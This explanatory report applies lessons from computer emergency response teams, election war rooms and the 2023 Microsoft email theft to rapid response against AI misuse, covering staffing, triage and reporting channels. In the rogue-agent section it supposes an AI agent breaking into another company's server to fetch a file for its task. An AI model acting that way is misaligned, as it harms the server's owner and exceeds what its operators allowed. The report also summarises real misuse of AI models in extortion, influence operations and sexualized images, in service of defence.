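# What Election War Rooms and Cyber Emergency Teams Teach About Rapid AI Incident Response

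## What election operations centers, cyber emergency teams and AI misuse responders do

Rapid incident response means finding harmful activity on a computer system while it is still happening, and limiting the damage before anyone fully understands the cause. Computer emergency response teams, known as CERTs, have done this for break-ins and malicious software since 1988, and many countries now have a national one. Social media companies began similar work around elections in 2018, in operations centers that the press called "war rooms". More recently, AI developers (the companies that train and run the most capable, or "frontier", AI models) have hired people to find and cut off customers who use a model to break into networks, spread propaganda or abuse others. This work is still new. By October 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been publishing such cases for about two and a half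 years, according to its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

### From the Morris worm to national teams

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris released a self-copying program onto the internet to show how weak network security was. He did not intend the damage, but the worm paralyzed machines across the United States. It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). *CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers* (Skierka, Morgus and colleagues, 2015) describes the first documented attempt at incident response, which Morris made himself. He anonymously sent out instructions for killing the worm, but they came too late. At DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the work of researchers at Berkeley and MIT.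 Neither man wanted to improvise like that again, and Scherlis wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team".

Fifteen days after the worm, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University had a DARPA-funded coordination center, the first CERT. A postmortem had blamed the extent of the damage on poor communication between the sites, several of which were working on the same problem. DARPA (1988) described the new team mainly as a way to connect people who could help. The agency argued that no single organization could keep enough expertise in house to respond alone, so the center would maintain a list of contacts among technical experts, site managers, officials, companies and investigators, and connect them quickly in an emergency. *CERT* (1990), published that March in the institute's magazine, Bridge, still held that the greatest challenges for site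 managers in an emergency were often "not technical" but problems of communication and coordination.

Other teams followed, first at universities and research networks and in the military. In 1990 eleven of them founded FIRST, a forum for sharing information about incidents, which had 320 member teams by March 2015. Dutch, German and Australian research networks set up teams in the early 1990s, and the Australian one served as the country's national team until 2010. Governments in Asia and Latin America funded their own teams from about 1996. A national CERT (or national CSIRT, for computer security incident response team) is a country's main point of contact for incidents, for organizations at home and counterparts abroad. A team's constituency is the set of organizations it is responsible for serving. Early teams had little authority over their constituencies and could only send alerts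 and recommendations, though Skierka and colleagues note that many later teams gained the power to act with little or no approval from senior management.

### Facebook's war room

Facebook, by contrast, owned its platform and could delete a post or an account without asking anyone's permission. But in 2016 almost nobody at the company took the threat seriously. Days after the US presidential election, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "pretty crazy" to think that false stories on Facebook had influenced the result (Liedtke, 2018, *Facebook's election 'war room' takes aim at fake information*). The company later acknowledged that it had run thousands of ads placed by Russian agents. Congress was angry, and talk of regulation grew.

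In September 2018, two months before the US midterm elections, Facebook opened a war room at its California headquarters, where about 20 people from its security, legal, policy and other departments sat together. *Facebook Hopes Election ‘War Room’ Can Repel a Flood of Election Interference* (Vanian, 2018) describes software that picked out posts as they went viral, and other tools that monitored Twitter and Reddit for campaigns likely to spread to Facebook. Samidh Chakrabarti, who directed the company's election work, argued that problems arise late, that every moment counts, and that people who sit together decide faster. He gave an example from the first round of Brazil's election that October, when staff spotted a false message that protests had delayed the vote by a day and removed it before it could go viral.

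This success story calls for caution because it comes from Facebook's own executives, on a press tour during which the company would not let reporters examine employees' screens. Chakrabarti also admitted that "bugs" had stopped Facebook from acting against some manipulation in the same round of the Brazilian election, and would not elaborate. Brazil's electoral court ordered the company to take down more than thirty links to false reports about one politician. Angelo Carusone of Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors misinformation, thought the effort was more about avoiding another public relations disaster. The Brazilian example makes it plausible that a team working in the same place can remove a false claim quickly once it has seen it, but nobody outside Facebook could tell how much the team missed.

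### The stages of a response

The terms for what these teams do come from cybersecurity. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), also known as SP 800-61 Revision 3, is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 edition described incident response as a cycle of four phases, which a separate team could usually complete in a day or two. Incidents now happen often and recovery can take weeks or months, so the new edition spreads the work across the whole organization and groups it under six functions. Three cover the work before an incident (Govern, Identify and Protect), and three cover the incident itself (Detect, Respond and Recover). Organizations are meant to apply lessons to all six continuously, instead of waiting until the end as in the old model.

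The stages of incident response are prepare, detect, triage, contain, recover and review. To prepare, an organization decides who has the authority to shut down what, writes playbooks (step-by-step instructions) for the most common kinds of incident, and tests them. Detection starts with software that filters a very large number of events down to a number that people can read. The organization declares an incident when the facts meet criteria it chose in advance. This is hard to time well because the signs of an attack often become clearer as it proceeds, and by then the damage may be much larger.

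In triage, someone checks that a report is real, then estimates the incident's severity and urgency. Nelson and colleagues call the evaluation and ranking of incidents "perhaps the most critical decision points" in the whole process, and advise against handling cases in order of arrival. Containment means keeping an incident from growing. A team can do it by hand or automatically, and the measure may be an emergency fix that has to be removed within hours or a permanent change. A team that leaves an attacker alone for a while can learn more about the attack, but the attacker may use the time to reach more systems. After containment, the team removes whatever the attacker left behind, restores normal service and checks that the restored systems are clean. It then writes an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons.

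NIST's definition of an incident includes violations of "acceptable use policies", so a customer who breaks an AI developer's rules can cause one even if no part of the developer's own systems has failed. But NIST wrote the guidance mostly for organizations defending themselves. When someone misuses an AI model, the model may be working normally while the damage falls on an airline, a newspaper's readers or a woman whose photograph someone has altered. The developer can close the account, but it cannot restore the airline's stolen records and may have to work out who the victims are.

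The difference shows in the steps listed on *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's page about the team that investigates misuse of its Claude models: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Disrupting means banning the accounts involved. Strengthening, which is roughly NIST's review stage, means using the findings to improve safeguards. The list leaves out recovery but includes a separate step for attribution, or working out who is behind the activity. Anthropic uses this routine regularly. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity, some found by automated safeguards and others by human investigators.

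### Live misuse and rogue agents

In live misuse, people are still using a deployed model in harmful ways when someone discovers it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven forms, from fraud and surveillance to work on biological and conventional weapons.

The first is a cyberattack. Criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to the ShinyHunters extortion group used Claude to help steal data and demand payment for not publishing it. One breach of a software company went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another breach, the attackers used a single stolen developer token (a digital pass) to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic says that methods it had documented in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The company describes its published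 cases as the most notable ones rather than typical misuse, so they show how fast an attack can go but not the average speed.

Influence campaigns move more slowly. OpenAI announced on October 8, 2026 that it had banned accounts behind two of them. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators pitched articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 of them. Their batches of social media comments attracted little attention.

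The third example happened in public. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimates that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated 3 million sexualized images over 11 days, including about 23,000 of children, as reported in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The two estimates cover different periods and categories of image, so they do not contradict each other.

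In all three cases a person intended the harm, whereas in a rogue-agent incident nobody did. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent breaks into another firm's server to get a file it needs. The server's owner has suffered a real intrusion, but no malicious customer directed it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also lists misuse separately from "autonomous action and loss of control" among the risks of frontier AI.

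Rogue-agent incidents are still useful evidence about response, because someone has to notice that the agent has gone wrong, judge how serious it is, stop it, and tell the owner of the server and perhaps a government. A developer that takes months to tell a victim about its own agent's intrusion has a problem with notification, whatever caused the intrusion. But these incidents reveal very little about misuse itself, and nothing about how often people abuse models, how abusers hide, or how quickly a banned customer returns under another name. Containment times need particular care, since stopping an agent on the developer's own computers is probably easier than shutting out a determined human with a supply of stolen accounts.

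### Sharing, reporting and responding

Discussions of AI incidents often conflate three activities. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, defines each separately, as follows:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, before anything has gone wrong | After a defined event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
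| Who to whom | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in all directions | Usually a company to an authority | Mainly the developer's own teams, with outside help as needed |
| What for | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing the harm |

Sharing depends on trust, and companies hold back if they fear that what they share will bring penalties or lawsuits. The Forum's members have had a voluntary agreement to share since March 2025. Reporting is usually a legal duty, so it needs a definition of which events count. The Forum thinks near misses and faint warning signs should generally be shared voluntarily, because a duty to report everything would hide the serious cases among minor ones.

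For acting within hours, the most important point is that a duty to report does not create a capacity to respond. A government can require developers to report every serious incident and still have nobody who can read a report at night, understand it and act on it. A company can also meet its reporting deadline while the abuse continues. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends building response capacity (named staff, clear procedures and ways to coordinate) in parallel with reporting duties. Those duties would bind the Forum's members, who stand to benefit from its advice to define reportable incidents narrowly and leave time for analysis, but the case for building capacity does not depend on that interest. A similar lesson came from the 1988 worm, when people at several sites were already working on the problem but lacked a way to coordinate.

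### Three clocks

"Response time" can refer to three intervals. Time to detect runs from the start of the misuse until someone who can act on it recognizes it. Time to contain runs from that recognition until the harm stops or falls sharply. Time to notify also starts at recognition, and runs until the people who need to know have heard, whether they are victims, authorities, other developers or the public.

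A developer can be slow to detect misuse or slow to act on it. The Grok images were public from the first day, so detection was hardly the problem, but X did not restrict the feature until January 14, 2026, about two weeks or more after the flood of images began. Even after that, the separate Grok app reportedly still produced such images. The British regulator, Ofcom, acted on reports about the images without waiting for a formal notice. It contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation on January 12, according to its *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026). In the Iranian campaign, detection seems to have been the slow part. The earliest article that OpenAI traced to the invented journalists dates from July 2025, some fifteen months before the company announced the bans, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the beginning.

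The extortion cases are the hardest test. If an attacker needs three hours to take over a company's cloud systems, a team that first meets the next morning can't stop the takeover and has to focus on what follows. Anthropic reports that one of the attackers went on to use a stolen API key, a credential that gives software access to an AI model, to target more organizations for roughly three weeks. Those three weeks include both the time taken to detect the misuse and the time taken to stop it. Better monitoring would help if nobody had noticed the key, and clearer authority to cut it off would help if somebody had.

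## How the teams are structured and staffed

A three-hour attack can begin and end on a Saturday night, so interrupting it depends on who is at work and which colleagues they can wake. Facebook's war room is the best-known attempt by a technology company to keep a team ready for this. National CERTs have dealt with the same staffing problem for longer, usually with far less money.

### Inside the 2018 war room

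Facebook's election war room was about 25 feet square, with screens on every wall and desk, according to an account on NewsLab. *Fighting Election Interference in Real Time* (Chakrabarti, 2018), Facebook's own description, puts the staff at "over two dozen", slightly more than the 20 or so that reporters described. They came from threat intelligence, data science, software engineering, research, legal and community operations, which took down posts. Liedtke reports that staff on duty could leave only for short bathroom breaks or to get food, which they ate at their desks.

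Dashboards in Facebook's war room tracked viral news, spam and attempts to keep people from voting, and an alarm went off when activity spiked. A data scientist then checked whether the spike reflected a real problem and, if so, passed it to the operations team. WAMC's *Facebook, Exploited By Influence Campaigns, Tries To Clamp Down With 'War Room'* also mentions a permanent video link to the company's election teams in Washington and Austin.

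Accounts of the hours Facebook staffed its war room conflict. SecurityWeek's *Facebook Launches ‘War Room’ to Combat Manipulation* says the center was working at peak times for the United States and Brazil, with plans to go to 24 hours a day. NewsLab reports that it was staffed for 20 hours a day, "soon to be 24", while Fox News' *Facebook builds election ‘war room’ ahead of midterms* says the team was already working around the clock. The most likely explanation is that Facebook was still extending the hours in mid-October, less than three weeks before the US vote.

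The 20 team leaders in the room represented 20,000 workers from across the company, according to Fox News. Liedtke notes that most of those workers were contractors and that more than 20 teams coordinated them. The leaders were useful in the room because each could set a whole department to work. An AI developer that copied the room without the departments would be able to see a problem clearly but would have few means of dealing with it.

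### The claim of "a couple of hours"

Chakrabarti told reporters on the press tour that the team could go from detecting a spike in hate speech or voter suppression to acting on it "in just a couple of hours". His article gives two examples from Brazil. Facebook removed a false post saying election day had been postponed in under an hour, and other versions within two hours. After the first-round results, the software detected a surge of hateful posts that seemed meant to incite violence against people from the country's Northeast, and the operations team removed them within two hours of the alert. He told SecurityWeek's reporter that without the war room, the false election posts might have stayed up for days.

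Nobody outside Facebook measured these times, and the company chose both examples. The figures also cover only part of the delay. In the hate speech case, the time is counted from the alert, which leaves out how long the posts had already been up. Chakrabarti's accounts of the first case also differ slightly. He told Vanian that Facebook had removed the message before it could go viral, but he wrote in his article that it had begun to go viral when the company caught it.

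Outsiders were skeptical at the time. Molly McKew, who researched information warfare, told Liedtke that the operation was too opaque for anyone to tell whether it helped or was just a "temporary conference room with a bunch of computer monitors in it". Robert Hackett, a columnist at Fortune, thought it looked like a PR stunt but said it made the company's work more tangible to its employees and to regulators. Kevin Mandia, who ran FireEye, a security firm that had Facebook as a client, guessed that investigators had found only 3 to 5 percent of Iranian and Russian influence operations. If he was roughly right, fast removal applied to only a small share of the problem.

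Two hours is still believable for the kind of case Chakrabarti described, in which a post is clearly false, a rule clearly forbids it, and the company owns the platform. AI misuse is often harder to identify. A developer can ban an account as quickly as Facebook could delete a post, but requests to probe a server may come from a criminal or from a security tester hired by the server's owner, and telling them apart may take most of the two hours.

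### From a room to a way of working

When the pandemic began, Facebook moved its election war room, by then called the Elections Operations Center, online. The remote version ran for every caucus, primary, party convention and presidential debate up to the autumn of 2020. *Preparing for Election Day* (Rosen, 2020) describes staff working in "pods", small groups organized around current threats. One tool tracked spikes in hate speech and voter interference across all 50 states in near real time and sent alerts to the operations teams.

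About 40 teams from a safety and security staff of more than 35,000 contributed to Facebook's election work, according to the company's *Helping to Protect the US 2020 Election* (2020). Facebook began planning two years before the vote. Because it expected a contested result, it kept the center open until after the inauguration in January 2021, according to Rosen's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021). The New York Times' *On Election Day, Facebook and Twitter Did Better by Making Their Products Worse* describes "huge, around-the-clock teams" at the social media companies on Election Day.

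In 2018 Chakrabarti insisted that nothing could replace having everyone in the same room. Rosen gives no removal times for 2020, so we can't tell whether the remote center was slower. The mix of departments, though, has hardly changed since 2018. Meta (2026), formerly Facebook, announced in February that it was still running the center for the November midterms and Brazil's presidential election, with staff from threat intelligence, data science, engineering, research, operations and legal. An AI developer should probably copy that mix before deciding whether the team needs to share a room.

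It is much less clear how many people do the work. Meta (2022) described "hundreds of people" permanently embedded in more than 40 teams. In the same year, Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO* reported that the company had dispersed a core election team of more than 300, leaving roughly 60 people who worked mainly on elections. Both counts could be right if most of Meta's hundreds also had other duties. In 2024 Meta again promised to run the center, but Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* lists a New York Times report from that September which found no "war room". Perhaps the center still operated, but without a dedicated room. Meta's 2026 announcement reports more than $30 billion in safety and security spending over ten years, but gives no headcount or hours.

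For the same midterms, Richardson (2026) writes in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google's Trust & Safety team and its Threat Intelligence Group "work around the clock" against cyberattacks and coordinated influence operations, but does not give the teams' sizes. *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy* (Sifaoui, 2025) describes how X rewrote that policy in November 2025. Enforcing the policy requires staff, but Elon Musk had confirmed in 2023 that the company's election integrity team was "gone", according to AFP's *Musk guts X's election integrity teams ahead of major votes* (2023).

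TikTok has used similar names for different things. *Our commitment to election integrity* (Han, 2022) announced an "Elections Center", which was a page in the app with voting information. In 2024 TikTok formed an advisory group of outside experts on election policy. Both may be worthwhile, but neither can take down a false post in the middle of the night. A regulator who hears that a company has an "election center" or a "safety team" should ask whether it has staff on shift.

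### How a national CERT is organized

Unlike a company's team, a national CERT has a public mandate that sets out its authority and duties. *How to Set Up CSIRT and SOC* (Taurins, 2020), a guide written for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that the mandate usually takes two documents. The first is a law, national strategy or government order, which gives the team its authority because nothing less can bind a country's many separate organizations. The second is an order from the organization that hosts the team, which lists the team's tasks and services. The host may be an existing agency or a new one, but a new one needs its own management and legal processes before anyone can approve the team's budget.

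The mandate also defines the constituency, which may be one industry or a whole country. Governments have to settle who pays for the team, who supervises it and to whom it reports. Getting from a preliminary mandate to full operation commonly takes two to three years. Taurins adds that teams often fail to do their job because their budget doesn't match their mandate. A government that adds AI incidents to its CERT's duties without adding money is likely to repeat this mistake.

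To choose its services, a CERT can turn to FIRST's *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework* (2019), in effect a menu with five areas:

- **Event management:** monitoring systems and analyzing what the monitoring turns up.
- **Incident management:** accepting reports, analyzing incidents and the evidence they leave, helping with recovery, and coordinating everyone involved.
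- **Vulnerability management:** dealing with weaknesses in software, ideally before attackers use them.
- **Situational awareness:** keeping track of current threats and what they mean for the constituency.
- **Knowledge transfer:** training, exercises and advice.

Cybil Portal's *FIRST CSIRT Services Framework (Version 2.1)* (2019) notes that no team has to provide every service it lists. Taurins advises new teams to offer only the services their mandate requires and to do them well. Incident handling is the only service a CERT can't leave out.

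A separate group called a security operations center, or SOC, often handles event management. Its analysts watch for technical signs of an attack. In a large organization, the SOC is the first tier, where analysts see every alert, register the incidents they find, and send the difficult ones to the response team. Taurins divides the response team into duty officers, incident handlers, senior handlers with more advanced training in how attackers break in, and a manager who oversees the handling. With tiers, people with basic training can do the first sorting at night and wake the few who can analyze an unfamiliar attack only when needed.

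A small CERT has 3 to 7 people, a medium one 10 to 15, and a large one 30 to 60. Teams of up to about seven usually work as a single unit under one manager, and those with more than ten split into units by service. By this measure, Meta's 60 or so election specialists in 2022 would have been a large CERT, and the staff of the 2018 war room would have fallen between medium and large.

Like Facebook or a SOC, an AI developer can act directly on its own systems, but when the damage is on someone else's network, it has to advise and coordinate as a CERT does. It therefore needs people who can suspend an account and people who can talk to a victim's engineers, and these may not be the same people.

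### The arithmetic of round-the-clock cover

A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee is paid for 40 of them. If a fifth of that paid time goes to leave and training, 32 hours remain for the desk. Keeping one seat filled around the clock therefore takes

168 / (40 × 0.8) = 5.25 people.

Staffing ten seats around the clock takes 52.5 people, or 53 in practice. Taurins counts shifts instead and gets a slightly higher figure, six people per seat. Keeping two people on every eight-hour shift takes six teams of two, or 12 employees, costing at least €480,000 a year in 2020 salaries. Each person then spends an average of 28 hours a week on shift, which leaves some slack for illness, handovers and resignations. Adding this cover to a small CERT with a manager and two incident handlers would increase its staff from 3 to 15 and its payroll about fivefold.

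Many teams therefore settle for less cover. Some work only in business hours. Others keep one person on duty to answer emergency calls, or pay an outside firm to register reports and do the first triage at night and on weekends. A team can also have an existing network operations center, which is already staffed at all hours, take the first call, follow a simple script and phone an expert if necessary. The table compares four levels of cover, using the same assumptions about working time.

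| Cover | People needed | What happens to a warning at 3 a.m. on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Two seats in office hours | 3 | It waits until Monday morning |
| A duty phone shared by six existing staff | No new hires; each is on call one week in six | One person wakes up, logs in and catches up |
| Two seats around the clock | 11 (12 by Taurins' method) | Two people who are already at work read it |
| Ten seats around the clock | 53 | Several specialists start on it together |

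Office hours cover only 40 of the week's 168 hours. A team that works only then would miss most attacks even if attackers chose their times at random, and they have good reason to prefer nights and weekends. The duty phone covers most of the remaining hours for very little money. If the person on call needed half an hour to get online and understand the case, they would still have had two and a half hours to cut off the attacker's access to the model in the three-hour cloud takeover that Anthropic described. Staffing ten seats around the clock would save perhaps half an hour, at the cost of about 50 salaries.

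On-call staff can respond only once they are alerted. An automatic alarm can alert them when the signal is clear, such as a known stolen credential coming back into use, but a person has to review ambiguous signals first. A large developer would probably do best with two staffed seats for first triage, backed by on-call rosters for a threat investigator, an engineer who can change the model's safeguards, a lawyer, and an executive who can suspend a major customer. This would take about 11 hires, plus duty weeks for existing staff. Offices in distant time zones would spare most of them night shifts but would not reduce the number of hours to fill.

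On-call rosters have limits too. Being on call one week in six requires six people with the same skill, and a smaller company may not have six specialists in biological weapons. Being on call is also tolerable only if calls are rare. If they come most nights, the company should hire a night shift.

### What the AI developers have disclosed

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) names the company's Intelligence and Investigations, Safety, Security, and Integrity teams, which look for patterns of misuse and investigate deceptive campaigns, including covert influence operations. OpenAI says these teams may take actions such as restricting or ending a customer's access, but it does not say how many people work on them, whether anyone is on duty at night, or how long a case usually takes.

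Anthropic reports 832 bans for cyber misuse in about a year, or more than two a day, before counting fraud, influence operations or weapons. Many of these cases probably didn't need a decision within the hour, but the threat intelligence team's load still looks like steady daily work for a permanent staff.

Google, the parent company of Gemini's developer, Google DeepMind, already had large security and abuse teams. Richardson's phrase "around the clock" is more definite about hours than OpenAI's statement, but it refers to Google's platforms in general. The statement doesn't specify how many people on those teams can recognize misuse of Gemini, or whether they or DeepMind's own staff would handle it.

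CERTs have a convention that could fill some of these gaps. It is good practice for a team to publish a profile in a standard format, RFC 2350, which gives its name, contact details, time zone, encryption keys, mandate, policies and services. Taurins treats this as a normal part of setting up a team. An AI developer could publish the same page at almost no cost and add the hours when a person reads urgent reports. If a company worries that these hours would show attackers when its cover is thin, it could instead promise a maximum response time for urgent reports, day or night, and keep its shift plan private. A bank or a government agency needs only the promise, and it can check afterward whether the developer kept it.

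### Standing teams and surge teams

Facebook could open its war room weeks before a vote because the date was known in advance. Such a surge team borrows people from their usual jobs for a limited time and is much cheaper than a permanent team. Filling 20 seats around the clock takes 105 people by the formula above, but 56 are enough if everyone works 60 hours a week and nobody takes leave. People will accept that schedule for the last weeks of a campaign, but are unlikely to for a year.

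Even for elections, the case for relying on surges was weaker than it looked. In October 2018 Katie Harbath, who led Facebook's work with governments and politicians, told Vanian that the company would decide after the midterms whether to keep the war room for later elections. Two years later, Rosen wrote that Facebook had worked on more than 200 elections since 2016, or about one a week. Most of them surely needed less attention than an American presidential race, but a company with users in nearly every country nearly always has another election to prepare for.

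AI misuse doesn't follow a schedule. The criminals who stole data with Claude's help chose their own moment, and users began using Grok to digitally undress people during the Christmas and New Year holidays, when many offices have the fewest staff. A developer with only a surge team would have to notice that it needed the team before assembling it, and the people who might notice would be busy with other work. It therefore needs a standing team for detection, triage and the first hours of containment. Nobody appears to have tested standing and surge teams against the same kind of abuse, so this conclusion rests on the timing of the cases and on the arithmetic.

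A standing team is expensive and easy to cut in a quiet year, as the dispersal of Meta's election staff suggests. Between emergencies, though, its members can work on slower cases, such as the Iranian campaign with its invented journalists, where a few more days of investigation matter more than a fast reaction. They can also use what they find to build better alarms.

Surges are still useful on top of this. Developers know some dates in advance, including major elections and the releases of their own models, when customers get new capabilities and nobody yet knows how they will abuse them. A large incident also calls for extra people at short notice. They will be of little help if they spend the first hours waiting for passwords and permission to see customer data, so the developer has to choose them, train them and set up their access beforehand.

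## How a warning reaches the team

Warnings of abuse come from a team's own monitoring, users, trusted outside partners, other companies and victims. On a social network, users are a strong source because thousands of strangers may see a bad post and any of them can report it. A conversation with a chatbot usually has only one human reader, although the Grok images were public, and someone planning a break-in will not report it. AI developers therefore rely more on monitoring, which shows what a customer asked for but often not what happened next. Victims can see the damage but seldom know whether the attacker used a model, or whose.

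### The Election Integrity Partnership's tickets

In 2020 no US government agency was responsible for monitoring and correcting false claims about voting, so local election officials had no central place to report the claims they found. Four research organizations, including the Stanford Internet Observatory, formed the Election Integrity Partnership 100 days before the presidential election to fill this gap. *The Long Fuse* (Election Integrity Partnership, 2021), the partnership's own account, describes in unusual detail how warnings traveled. Analysts worked four-hour shifts that covered 12 hours a day for most of the partnership's nine weeks of operation. In the last week before the vote, all 120 analysts took part and coverage grew to 16 to 20 hours a day.

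Every suspicious claim became a ticket, a record in the Partnership's tracking software. A first-tier analyst checked that the claim was about voting, archived the post, looked for an existing fact-check and suggested a priority. A senior analyst then traced where the claim came from and how far it had spread. Finally, a manager decided whether to alert a platform, ask an election official for the facts, publish an explanation or keep watching. Staff alerted a platform by "tagging" it, which let the platform's representatives see the ticket and reply there.

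On October 13, for example, a civil society group reported a Facebook post whose well-meant voting advice was wrong in some states. The first analyst found that people were copying the text word for word onto other platforms. A senior analyst tagged Facebook and Twitter, and the manager added the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that could warn election officials elsewhere. Another analyst watched the ticket until both platforms answered, then closed it.

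The Partnership processed 639 tickets within its scope between September 3 and November 19, 142 of them on Election Day. It logged almost as many new tickets from November 2 to 4 (240) as in the previous two months (269). It tagged an outside organization in 363 cases. TikTok responded to 90% of its tickets (36 of 40), Google to 89% (41 of 46), Twitter to 84% (185 of 220) and Facebook to 76% (120 of 158).

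A response meant only that the platform had confirmed it was investigating. In December, the researchers ran a program that visited all 4,832 links in the tickets to see what had happened to them. The platforms had labeled 21% and put a warning screen in front of 1%. Another 13% were gone, though users may have deleted some of those themselves. Nothing visible had happened to the other 65%, so the channel was much better at getting a platform's attention than at getting a post removed. The platforms were free to decide that a post broke none of their rules, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

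The data on speed are harder to use. The Partnership reports that platforms often answered within minutes of being tagged, particularly on Election Day, and that the median time from opening a ticket to a platform's response dropped substantially as the vote approached. But that interval includes the Partnership's own work, and managers sometimes tagged a platform hours, or in rare cases days, after an analyst opened the ticket. The Partnership, the platforms or both could have become faster. An AI developer with a similar channel should record when a report arrives, when a person first reads it and when someone decides what to do, so that it knows which step to fix.

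Outside partners also noticed different problems than the analysts did. The Partnership's own members created 79% of the tickets. The Center for Internet Security, which mostly passed on reports from election officials, supplied only 16%, but it raised half of the tickets about fake official election accounts and four of the nine about phishing (messages that trick people into giving up personal information). Election officials are quick to notice when someone impersonates them. For an AI developer, the equivalent partners would be banks, hospitals and national CERTs. Such a channel still has gaps where nobody takes part; some states sent the Partnership many reports, while others sent few or none. It can also become a political target. Critics began to call this one a "speech police", the phrase in the title of RealClearInvestigations' *How the Federal Private Speech Police Operated in Election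 2020* (2023).

A ticket often covered a single post, which let analysts start quickly but made it persistently hard to follow a rumor that died down and then came back in many places at once. Staff had to link the tickets by hand, which took a lot of work and risked losing information.

### Intake at a CERT

CERTs have long had to handle several reports of the same incident. Jokić's (2023) guide for new staff, *Introduction to Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)*, describes the usual arrangement. The team publishes a single phone number, email address or web form for reports and keeps its members' individual addresses private so that nobody bypasses the shared contact point. In most teams, one employee handles incoming reports for a week or a month at a time. Even if software receives the reports, a person has to verify them. Anyone who reports an incident must leave contact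 details, because the first report rarely contains everything the team needs.

Each report gets a unique number, which the reporter and the team quote in every later message. The number should reveal nothing about the incident, so many teams generate it at random. The ticket with that number holds all the messages, files and actions, with exact times, so that a colleague can take over the case and nobody forgets it. The ticket also helps the team recognize when two reports concern the same incident and merge them.

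Merging reports can go wrong in two ways. If the team opens several tickets for one incident, different people may repeat the same work or give conflicting advice. If it mistakenly adds a new report to an old ticket, the attack it describes goes unnoticed in a case that somebody thinks is under control. This can happen when the person reporting the attack quotes an old ticket number. Jokić also warns that staff may misread a report and reject it, or forward it to the wrong colleague. Adding a new report to an old ticket is the more dangerous merging error for an AI developer, since a banned customer who comes back under another name may look like part of a closed case.

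National teams receive few enough reports for people to read them all. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 1,249 in the third quarter of 2025, about 14 a day, according to its *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025*. It passed 110 to specialists because they might have national importance and put the rest through a general process. In the next quarter, it graded 887 reports as minor and four as significant, according to its *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*. Britain's NCSC received 1,727 tips in the year to August 2025, fewer than five a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025) reports that 429 of them needed the agency's support and that 204 incidents were nationally significant. About one tip in eight was therefore serious, a far higher share than automated monitoring usually achieves.

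### An email theft that a customer noticed

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people through Microsoft's cloud service. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that let them forge digital passes to almost any mailbox on the service. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft learned of the theft only when the State Department reported it.

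The department's security staff caught the theft through a log that records each time a program opens a mailbox item. They had used the log to work out which programs normally opened which mailboxes, and had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for anything unusual. The alert went off in mid-June. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on Friday, June 16. Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had used stolen passwords or infected devices, and took another ten days to discover the forged passes. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

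Only customers who paid for a premium license could see the log. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), by the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, states that the two agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed the theft. The Commerce Department, which had a cheaper license, heard from Microsoft on June 23. It asked for its logs, but Microsoft had never collected the detailed records for customers without the premium license and could only start then. Microsoft first told Commerce that the theft had happened on June 21, but later logs showed that the hackers had been in since June 6. British victims lacked the enhanced logs too, so Britain's NCSC could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

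The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers include such logs at no extra charge. Microsoft had already begun to offer them free in July 2023, after lawmakers publicly rebuked it, CIO Dive reports. Free logs are only part of the answer, because few organizations analyzed this log in detail, and the State Department's rules drew on three years of experience with odd mailbox activity. A small company would struggle to do the same, but it could at least give the logs to someone who knows how to read them, which Commerce could not do.

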